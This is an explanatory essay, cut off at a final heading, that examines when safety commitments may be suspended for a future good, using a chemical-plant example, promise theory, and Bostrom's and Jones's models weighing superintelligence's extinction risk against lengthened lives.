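# Suspending Safety Commitments for the Sake of a Future Good

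## What a safety commitment is and how it can be suspended

A safety commitment is a public promise to keep a protection in place, or not to act without it, even when acting looks attractive. For example, a railway may promise to stop trains on any line whose signals have failed. Some AI developers have published conditions under which they would hold a model back. Suspending such a commitment means setting it aside temporarily while claiming that it still stands and will apply again. People who ask for a suspension often argue that the protection is keeping them from achieving a great future good or averting a coming disaster. Moral and political philosophers have long debated the parts of this argument, mostly in discussions of promising, rights and emergency powers.

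In a hypothetical case, the owner of a chemical plant has publicly pledged never to run it without its second containment, a sealed shell that holds back whatever escapes from the vessels inside. The shell fails, and the owner asks to run the plant without it for six months to make a new medicine. Running without the shell would raise the chance of a lethal release over that period from 0.05% to 1%. A release would kill 1,000 neighbours. The medicine would save 50 people if it works, but nobody yet knows how likely that is.

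### What a promise adds to an intention

Suppose the owner had never pledged anything and merely intended to keep the shell in working order. Her intention would have been worth something to the neighbours, but it would have lasted only as long as her reasons for it, and if those changed she would have owed them at most a warning. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, illustrates this contrast between intending and promising with two friends who arrange to meet. Either may call it off in good time, but owes an apology or some compensation if the other is already waiting in a restaurant she dislikes. If one of them promised to come, however, she has to come unless the other releases her.

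Some philosophers, including Singer and MacCormick, think that even a promise obliges its maker only to prevent the harm that others would suffer by relying on it, which mainly means giving notice in time. On their view, a letter to the neighbours might be enough if it arrived early enough for them to avoid that harm. For people who bought houses near the plant because of the pledge, any letter would probably have come too late.

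The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what the promise adds, which he called an exclusionary reason. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter 2024) quotes his definition of it as a "second-order reason to refrain from acting for some reason". First-order reasons are ordinary reasons that count for or against doing something, such as that the journey is long or the food will be good. A second-order reason affects which of those reasons one may act on. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education by the son's interests alone. Sending the son to a private school would force Colin to keep his job, and he badly wants to resign and write a book. That is a good reason against the school, but because of his promise Colin may not act on it.

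Raz calls a promise a protected reason because it gives its maker a reason to do what was promised and excludes some of the reasons against doing it. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) explains that this exclusion has nothing to do with weight. A promise to meet someone for lunch is a small matter, but it rules out staying away because the neighbour is giving a delicious brunch, even though the brunch is as attractive as ever. Likewise, a parent who pays high fees and organises a long commute because of a promise like Colin's still has every reason to mind the money and the travelling. The lunch promise does not exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, however, so that need can outweigh the promise in the ordinary way.

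Commitments differ in which considerations they exclude and in how strong they are against the rest. Faggion calls the first a commitment's scope and criticizes Raz's later work for conflating the two. An owner who requests a suspension because the good at stake is enormous is making an argument about strength, which does not help her if the commitment excludes that kind of good.

The pledge surely excludes the owner's profit from consideration, since promises usually exclude convenience and self-interest, though they do not require every sacrifice of either. Raz held that promises cannot exclude considerations of justice, so Colin may not kidnap someone for ransom to pay the school fees and then use his promise as an excuse. Saving fifty strangers' lives is a matter of neither self-interest nor justice. Faggion cites a case from Henry Sidgwick in which someone has promised spare income to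 an undeserving friend and so may not give it to a deserving hospital, which suggests that promises can exclude good done to third parties. Few people would extend that to letting fifty people die for the sake of a lunch. The plant is a harder case, because somebody always wants what a plant makes, and the pledge would exclude very little if the product's usefulness were enough to reopen it. The most natural reading is that the pledge excludes ordinary usefulness, while it remains disputed whether it excludes saving lives with the medicine.

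Most of Raz's examples are private, while safety commitments usually come from organisations. *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021) fits these commitments better because it uses public policies, social roles and organisations to explain why exclusion makes sense. It also concerns what can justify an act, whereas Raz was concerned with what moves the agent. That suits a company, whose motives outsiders can rarely inspect. The neighbours cannot tell whether the owner is thinking of the patients or the revenue, but they can ask which of the two she is entitled to cite.

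Kiesewetter rejects the idea that exclusion changes what anyone ought to do. He defends the balancing view, on which a person ought to do something if and only if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons for any alternative. He argues that when someone cannot both respect the exclusion and do what the balance of reasons favours, the exclusionary reason is always defeated. For the plant, this means that if the reasons for running it outweigh the reasons against, including the pledge, the owner ought to run it. Faggion replies to views of this kind that the point of a promise is assurance, and that a promiser who remains free to act on any reason she judges stronger gives none. This is a good explanation of why people want promises to exclude some reasons, but it does not quite refute the balancing view, because its defenders can count the loss of assurance among the reasons to be weighed.

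On another possible view, the owner may be right to run the plant and still wrong the neighbours by doing so. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, imagines that he has promised to go on holiday with someone and is injured shortly before they leave. If the injury alone is bad enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds him and he wrongs nobody. If the injury is milder but a much more attractive holiday has also turned up, the two together may give him sufficient reason to break his promise. But he would be acting partly on an attraction that the promise had ruled out as a reason, and his companion would have something to forgive. An owner who could show that running the plant was for the best might be in the same position towards the town.

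### Ulysses at the mast

A person who makes a verbal pledge can still break it. Jon Elster, a social theorist, studied a more physical way of committing oneself, which he called precommitment. His model is Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them and has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. Verbeek (2007) sets out Elster's definition in *Rational Self-Commitment*. The options left after a person binds herself must be a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had later, meaning that she loses at least one option and gains none. Binding herself must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without help.

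People normally want more options, so this needs explaining. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, says that people bind themselves against passion, against changes in their preferences, and against time-inconsistency, in which a plan that looked best in advance stops looking best when the moment to carry it out arrives. They remove an option, make it costlier, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. The owner of the plant could have installed an interlock that cuts the power whenever the shell fails, or lodged a large sum with the town to be forfeit if she ran without it. With either in place, her request would have looked different: she would have needed someone to untie her, or money to lose. (Elster later had doubts about how far self-binding works outside the individual case.)

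Verbeek thinks Elster's model leaves out that a decision can bind a person through reasons, not only through external constraints. In his version of the Ulysses story, Ulysses is an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He has decided to go home, but he expects to prefer the bar once they call to him. On Elster's account, the decision itself does not bind him, so he should take another street. Verbeek argues that plans are useful only if people do not reopen them at every step, so people are right not to reconsider a plan until they get new information. Ulysses also has reason to stick to his plan because he distrusts the judgement he will have outside the bar.

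That distrust is not always warranted. Verbeek's counterexample is Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys change their minds. Mark would be foolish to commit himself to avoiding girls for life, because he foresees a real change in what is good for him. An owner who asks for release from a pledge may resemble Mark or a sailor tempted by the Sirens' song. The shell's failure gives her no reason to reopen the pledge, since she made the pledge for exactly that situation. The medicine may be a real reason to reconsider, or it may be the kind of temptation the pledge was meant to guard against.

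In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. He gave them one order when he foresaw the danger, and he gives the opposite order from the mast, when he has heard the song and in that respect knows more. The first order settles the matter only if the crew have reason to think that hearing the song makes his judgement worse. Neighbours and regulators who receive the owner's request need a similar reason.

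### Breach, suspension, revision and escape clause

Suppose a school has told parents that no class will swim without a lifeguard present. If the lifeguard is ill one day and a teacher lets the class swim anyway and tells nobody, the school has breached its commitment, which still applied. The school suspends the commitment if the lifeguard resigns and it writes to parents that teachers alone will watch the pool until a replacement starts on the first of next month, when the rule will hold again. If the school instead drops the lifeguard for good and promises two teachers with first-aid training, it has revised the commitment, replacing it with another without claiming that the old one will return. An escape clause is a condition, written into the commitment in advance, under which its maker need not keep it. For example, if the school's original letter had made an exception for the shallow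 paddling pool, a class could paddle there without a lifeguard and still be within the rule.

In each version, children are in the water without a lifeguard. The versions differ in what the school said and when. Parents could read the exception for the paddling pool before they relied on the promise, but they learn the terms of a suspension only once the school already wants one. Even if the school announces the suspension and gives an end date, it still breaks its promise unless the parents have released it or an escape clause covers the case.

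A suspension can become a revision just as easily. If the first of the month passes without a new lifeguard, and then another month passes, at some point the school has changed its rule without saying so, and parents can't tell exactly when.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official British text, FCDO 1980) has one article on a fundamental change of circumstances and separate articles on the procedure and documents for ending, withdrawing from or suspending a treaty. A government that believes circumstances have changed since it signed therefore still has to follow the set procedure.

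Suspensions differ in purpose. An emergency exemption suspends a commitment to avert an imminent and grave harm, as when a hospital lets nurses work beyond their maximum hours while a flood keeps the next shift from arriving. A transitional exemption suspends a commitment until a better order or condition has been reached, as when the hospital lifts the same limit until it has opened and staffed a new wing. The hospital can't control when the flood recedes, but the new wing opens when the hospital finishes it, so the people who benefit from the long shifts also control how long the exemption lasts. The plant owner could present her six months as a rescue of patients who are dying now or as a stage on the way to a better medicine, and her choice affects what the neighbours should ask of her.

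### The future-benefit argument

The argument for suspending a safety commitment because doing so secures a large enough later good has six premises:

1. A great good is at stake.
2. The commitment blocks or delays that good.
3. Suspending the commitment makes the good likely enough.
4. The expected good exceeds the added risk.
5. The suspension does not wrong the people who bear the risk.
6. The suspension will end and the commitment will return.

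The conclusion is that whoever made the commitment may suspend it.

"Expected" in the fourth premise is used in the technical sense, in which the size of each possible outcome is multiplied by its probability. The added risk is the increase caused by the suspension, which for the plant is the increase from 0.05% to 1%. The second premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If another factory could make the medicine, the pledge doesn't block it. If the owner could make the medicine after repairing the shell, the pledge only delays it, and the good to count is the benefit of having it sooner.

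Exclusion matters to the fifth premise. If the pledge ruled out acting for the sake of what the plant produces, then on Owens's account the owner wrongs her neighbours by acting for that reason, however the benefits and harms compare. The argument as it stands would then fail, though Owens would allow that the owner might still have sufficient reason to go ahead.

Without the sixth premise, the other five are an argument for abandoning the commitment, and the owner would have to defend running without a second containment indefinitely. The fourth premise also depends on the sixth, because the 1% figure covers six months. If the six months become two years, the neighbours bear a risk that the original comparison didn't include.

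The argument is hard to judge because both simple answers to it are bad. If the owner may set her pledge aside whenever doing so looks better, she has hardly committed herself to anything, since she made the pledge for the occasions when running the plant would look attractive. The neighbours are back to relying on her judgment of whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But if she may never set it aside, she must leave the plant idle even if there are 50,000 patients instead of 50, or a whole country in an epidemic, and hardly anyone believes that. Many people therefore prefer a position in between, such as threshold deontology, which holds that limits on what one may do to people apply until keeping them would have very bad consequences. Someone then has to decide whether the case has reached that point, and so far only the owner has offered to do so.

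## Weighing present risk against future benefit

Taken together, the first four premises of the future-benefit argument claim that a suspension has positive expected value. With the cost of lost trust added, the claim in symbols is:

$$pB > \Delta r\,H + T$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the suspension produces the benefit, and $B$ is the size of the benefit. $\Delta r$ is the added risk of a disaster, $H$ is the harm a disaster would do, and $T$ is the trust lost by setting the promise aside. $B$, $H$ and $T$ have to be in the same unit, which for the chemical plant is lives.

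### The plant's break-even point

Running without the shell adds 0.95 percentage points to the chance of a release that would kill 1,000 neighbours, or 9.5 extra expected deaths. The medicine would save 50 patients if it works, so it must have at least a 19% chance of working ($50p = 9.5$) for the expected lives saved to match the expected deaths. This calculation doesn't include any effect on trust.

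Suspending the commitment damages trust in the owner whether or not the medicine works and whether or not anything leaks. Neighbours who no longer believe her may ignore her next warning to evacuate, and people in other towns may put less faith in the pledges of other plants. There is no good way to express this harm as a number of deaths. But if it were as bad as five deaths, the medicine would need a 29% chance of working to justify the suspension, and if it were worse than 40.5 deaths, even a certain cure would not justify it.

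The result is just as sensitive to the owner's risk estimate. If the risk without the shell is 2% instead of 1%, the required chance rises to 39%. If the risk is above 5.05%, even a medicine certain to save 50 people is not worth making this way. If she renews the six-month period twice, the expected extra deaths roughly triple.

The benefit shrinks if the pledge only delays the medicine. Suppose the repair takes six months and 20 of the 50 patients would die in the meantime. Running now would then save at most 20 lives, and the medicine would need a 47.5% chance of working for the suspension to be worthwhile. If only nine would die in the meantime, the suspension would not be worthwhile even if the medicine were certain to work.

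### A very large promised good

The rule gives sensible answers as long as the numbers are moderate. If the medicine would save 50,000 people, the break-even probability falls from 19% to 0.019%, or about one in 5,000. The danger to the neighbours then hardly matters. Even if running without the shell made a release certain, a 2% chance of a working medicine would be enough. If the owner claimed that her research might save five billion people, a chance of one in 500 million would be enough. Nobody can tell a chance like that from one ten times smaller, so the answer depends only on the size of the promised good, and the person promising it is usually the one who wants the suspension.

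In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered what may be the largest future good anyone has included in such a calculation. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that each of its roughly $10^{13}$ stars could support $10^{10}$ people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

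Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the case for speed looks overwhelming. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last years or decades. A delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the available time, whereas an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would lose all of it. He therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible.

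The plant shows why a larger future good can stop strengthening the case for haste. Suppose that a release would also destroy the only strain of bacteria that can produce the medicine. More patients would then increase both what the owner could lose and what she could gain. If waiting for the repair would only delay the medicine, having more patients spread over many future years would strengthen the case for waiting. Someone who asks to suspend a safety commitment for the sake of an immense future good therefore has to show that the suspension makes that good more likely, not just that it would come sooner.

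The argument assumes that value adds up across people, that a life counts for about as much however far in the future it is, and that people who don't exist yet count too. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, on which only effects on particular people count, would reach a different conclusion. If nobody then alive could live to enjoy the distant future, she would count extinction as the loss of about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive, which is terrible but comparable to other great disasters. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, she would have to weigh the risk of their dying in a catastrophe against the risk of their dying of old age before the benefits arrive, so speed would matter a great deal.

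### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026) returns to that second case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and quantifies it. He supposes that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, might cure ageing or might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive today and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

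Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation the patient will probably die within months. The operation could kill him at once, but if it works he gains many healthy years. (Who may decide to operate is a question about consent, which the comparison leaves open.)

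His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let $L_0$ be the average number of years that people now alive can expect without it, and $L_1$ the number they can expect if the launch succeeds. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, their expectation after choosing to launch is $(1-x)L_1$. Launching lengthens their lives on average if

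$$(1-x)L_1 > L_0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x < 1-\frac{L_0}{L_1}.$$

Bostrom sets $L_0$ at 40 years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For $L_1$ he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then $1-40/1400$, or about 97%.

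This is the same calculation as in the plant example, with years in place of deaths. A successful launch adds $L_1-L_0$ years and a failed one takes away $L_0$, so launching is worthwhile if $(1-x)(L_1-L_0) > xL_0$, which reduces to the same condition. The condition has no term for trust because nobody in the model makes a promise. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. When Bostrom supposes instead that success would add only 20 years, the break-even risk falls to 33%.

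### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. People die at a constant annual rate $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$. The expected remaining years of life if the launch comes at time $t$ are

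$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the life that people can expect while they wait. The other multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe faster than ordinary deaths take people out of the running. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which it stops being worthwhile:

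$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is then only eight months, and the launch still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If safety work halves the risk every year, $P^*$ is about 3.4%. Bostrom finds that the best wait is short when progress is either very fast or very slow, because fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch and slow progress reduces it too little to justify waiting. With no progress, launching at once is best even at a 95% risk.

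He then adds three complications. First, he discounts future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, while the ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. Second, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Third, he assumes that additional years are worth less as a life gets longer, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

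The table adds these complications one at a time. The delays are Bostrom's, and the break-even risks follow from his assumptions for the case where waiting does not improve safety.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk without safety progress | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
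| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| And extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting at 3%, an ordinary rate in economics, is enough to cut the break-even risk by more than half. The last row also depends on how quickly extra years lose their value. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which implies that a person would still accept the coin flip if heads multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6. That figure comes from people who were thinking about lives of ordinary length, and it is hard to know how they would value years lived after age 800.

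In these models, even if life after the launch were infinitely good, an immediate launch would be best only if the risk was already below about 34%, assuming 3% discounting and risk that falls by a tenth each year. Above that level, the gain in safety from waiting outweighs the loss from death and discounting. *Astronomical Waste* draws a similar lesson, but its argument allows much longer delays because galaxies last far longer than people who are going to die soon.

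The assumption of a constant death rate makes waiting look more expensive than it is. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Most people now alive will die decades from now, and a short delay doesn't cost them their chance. With 0.76% in the formula, the example that began with a 20% risk gives a launch at about 6% after some eleven years, instead of at 18.6% after eight months. (The right delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people waiting grow older and their death rate rises.)

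#### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety work may also progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what AGI will be like. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He supposes that the risk would then fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

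Under these assumptions the best pause is usually short and comes late. In one scenario AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months, and if it is 50%, about 16 months. Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the wait for AGI. When AGI would otherwise be ten years away and today's risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip the wait entirely and then pause for about 16 months. His practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause.

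This advice depends on a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. That is a reasonable guess, but someone who rushes through the early years because of it cannot get them back if the burst never comes. The advice also requires somebody who has just moved as fast as possible to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for one developer to pause by using up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. He adds that whatever lead anyone has amounts to a few months.

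When the model includes safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the tests go well and wait if they don't, with no fixed date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by almost two years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. This rule is itself a safety commitment, and Bostrom notes that its value depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that suspends the rule because the future benefit is large loses the value of testing, and the calculation that produced the rule already included the size of that future benefit.

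### How much the utility function matters

The economist Charles Jones (2023) asked a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is used, and society chooses how long to use it. He chose a growth rate favorable to AI and describes his risk figures as "completely made up"; his aim was to find out which assumptions most affect the answer.

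The result depends partly on the utility function, which describes how well off people are at each level of consumption. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States that multiple is about six, since estimates put a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. In Jones's model, society should keep running the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is ten.

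As people get richer, more money adds less to their lives, so each year of life becomes worth more in comparison. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is six plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with present consumption set to one. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold before this multiple reaches ten. That takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction in that time.

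With γ = 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. Society then runs the AI for only four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it accepts a 2% chance. Economists commonly use all of these values of γ. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target falls to five. The multiple is already six, so society should not run the AI at all under any of the three values.

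With γ at 2, utility also has an upper limit, so even an infinite benefit no longer justifies an enormous risk. On Jones's figures, life now has a utility of six and life with infinite consumption has a utility of seven. A society offered unlimited wealth should therefore accept a one-time extinction risk of at most $1-6/7$, or about 14%. This calculation has the same form as Bostrom's break-even formula, with utility in place of years.

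Jones found one major exception: if AI also lengthens life, large risks of extinction can be acceptable even for cautious values of γ. The benefit is then in the same units as the loss, and it isn't limited by the falling value of extra consumption. This explains most of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's high thresholds. When someone asks to suspend a safety commitment, it therefore matters a great deal whether the promised benefit is more wealth or more life, because the tolerance for risk that comes from curing ageing doesn't apply to faster growth alone.

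### Objections to the surgery calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper mainly for what it leaves out. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because, if anyone objects to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when the other half of the analysis might come too late to matter.

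Bostrom addressed this when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online. He wrote in an opening note that he had planned an analysis covering future generations, left it out because of length, and might never write it. In reply to readers, he said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is useful to work out separately what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to act on the results, because the missing analysis could reverse them.

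Counting future people could justify a much longer delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that it takes about 28 years to reach 1%. If only present people count, the best delay at Bostrom's death rate is eight months. *Astronomical Waste* implies that 28 years is a trivial delay if it removes 19 percentage points of existential risk, unless waiting exposes humanity to comparable dangers from other sources. One reader raised the related problem that counting only present people would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on slim chances of immortality. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, any chance above 3% would have been enough, and most such gambles would have ended in extinction before later generations were born.

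Counting future people doesn't produce a comfortable rule either. Häggström cites Bostrom's claim, from another paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally as a guide to policy. A government could use it to excuse almost any harm done in the name of safety, so arguments for caution also face the difficulty with very large goods.

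Häggström next objects that the calculation measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Another reader of the paper similarly said that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children is a reason to wait while concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in the analysis he had postponed, and suggested that AI might help people understand their world better than they do now.

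As Häggström points out, the answer about parents and children covers only people who are already alive. And if most people strongly want humanity to continue after they die, even a person-affecting view could count that preference, because the people who hold it already exist. A model that leaves it out underestimates what they stand to lose.

The averages also hide a conflict between people of different ages. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. But a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the same annual risk of dying as everyone would have after a successful launch in the model, so she would lose almost no life expectancy by waiting a few more years for a safer system.

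Bostrom could also have said more about other ways of living longer. His main results compare superintelligence with a future in which medicine never does much about ageing, though he does test what happens if the death rate falls sharply before the launch. In one scenario, where AGI is already available and its initial risk is 80%, this lengthens the best pause from about 6 years to 18, or to about 34 with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. He also grants that waiting 50 years might make sense if a 90% reduction in age-related decline were only five years away. But he thinks quick gains are unlikely, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people worldwide.

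But he never estimates how likely such treatments are over the next few decades, and in the simplest model the break-even risk depends heavily on that likelihood. Suppose that people now alive have a one-in-ten chance of getting the 1,400 years by some safer route. Their expected remaining life without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 176, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is one in two, the break-even risk is 49%.

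### From the calculation to a particular actor

Bostrom and Jones calculate which risks are worth taking under assumptions about whose interests count, what benefits follow and how fast safety improves. Their results establish that a high risk of disaster doesn't by itself prove that going ahead is irrational, because people can also die without the benefit. The results also show which disagreements matter most. A person who rejects the 97% figure may believe that the technology is more dangerous than its developers admit, but she may equally well discount the future, care about later generations or expect ageing research to succeed without superintelligence.

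Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. In his models, someone can choose the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it and different actors want different things. He lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could make matters worse, such as shifting the work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban. These are reasons to doubt some pauses, but they don't justify releasing any developer from a promise it has already made.

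A single developer needs a different calculation, because the 97% figure compares launching with never launching, while suspending a safeguard usually only brings the launch forward. Suppose the suspension saves three months. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.5 million people would otherwise die in that time, or roughly 0.19% of everyone alive. If only length of life counts, the suspension is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.19 percentage points to the risk of killing everyone. If a competitor would have launched at the earlier date anyway, the suspension saves no time and has no benefit to offset any risk it adds.

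A suspension can wrong people even if its expected benefits outweigh its risks. Bostrom notes that the risk in his simplest model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the model favours a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people so that the remaining 4% can live for 1,400 years, because the average comes to 56 years instead of 40. Very few people would think this makes the launch permissible. Similarly, a plant owner whose medicine has a 25% chance of working has passed her break-even point, if trust is left out, but she would be risking her neighbours' lives for the chance to save a different group of people, the patients.

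## Reasons to keep the commitment when only results count

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they cannot object that the plant owner would wrong her neighbours in some way that the results leave out. Many still deny that they must approve every suspension with a positive expected value. Whoever calculates that value can get it wrong, and if she stands to gain from a suspension, her mistakes will tend to favour it. Keeping the commitment even when breaking it looks better may therefore give better results over time.

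### Two levels of moral thinking

The British utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow general principles they have learned, such as keeping promises and not stealing. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected. Thomas Nagel explains in his London Review of Books review that critical thinking makes no use of moral intuitions. Hare thought that the logic of moral concepts alone determined the rules of critical thinking, and that this kind of thinking led to utilitarianism.

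Hare imagined an archangel, who knows everything relevant and has no biases, so can always work out the best act, and a "prole", who can only follow principles. Ordinary people are in between, so Hare wanted them to choose their principles by critical thinking in calm moments and then mostly follow those principles without recalculating. On his account, the owner should settle her rule about the second containment while the shell is working and nobody has offered her a medicine to make.

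According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought people should go back to critical thinking when their principles conflict, or when something "highly unusual" about a case makes them ask whether the principles fit it. The owner can claim both, since keeping her pledge conflicts with saving the patients and a new medicine is unusual almost by definition. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to use critical thinking very frequently. If so, the principles offer little protection when the owner most wants to break them.

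Hare knew that people bend their moral reasoning to suit themselves, and this gives him a partial answer. The owner can use critical thinking in advance to decide which conflicts would justify running the plant, and write those into the pledge as exceptions. That leaves only the cases she didn't foresee. But she knows she adopted the principle only because it is useful, and she will find it hard to stay committed to it on a day when keeping it seems to be causing deaths.

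### The charge of rule worship

Rule consequentialism gives principles a more important role, because it judges acts by rules and rules by their results. In the version Brad Hooker defends in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. The owner then has to ask what would happen if everyone in her position felt free to suspend a pledge whenever the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks. Plants would run without containment fairly often, and their neighbours would stop relying on pledges.

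J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher and a utilitarian himself, thought this approach irrational. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he supposed that following a rule gives the best results 99% of the time. The rule is a good guide for people who have no time to think. But someone who follows it when she knows her case is an exception allows misery she could have prevented. Smart called this "rule worship". If the owner knew that running the plant for six months would save 50 patients and hurt nobody, Smart would ask what the pledge was still protecting.

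Hooker replies that rule consequentialism doesn't have to start from an overriding aim of producing the most good. He defends it because it fits people's considered moral beliefs better than its rivals do. This answers the charge that the theory contradicts its own purpose, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about results.

A better reply for someone who counts only results is that Smart's example assumes knowledge the owner doesn't have. Smart stated his objection for someone who completely trusts her own calculations to be impartial. The same article describes an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. Smart expects him to exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children and to other people's faith in marriage vows. The man will probably do more good by trusting common-sense morality than by trying to calculate, and a plant owner with a medicine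 to sell is in much the same position.

David Lyons raised a different problem in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If a rule does badly in some cases, adding an exception for those cases would improve its results, and with enough exceptions the rule would recommend the same acts as direct calculation. Rule consequentialists usually answer that people have to learn and apply the rules. "Keep your pledges unless breaking them would do more good" would work well for perfect reasoners, but people would make many mistaken exceptions, and nobody could rely on a pledge made under it. Hooker includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. His theory would therefore probably let the owner run the plant in a severe epidemic, as long as people can recognise a disaster reliably enough for such a rule to do more good than harm.

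### Corrupted hardware

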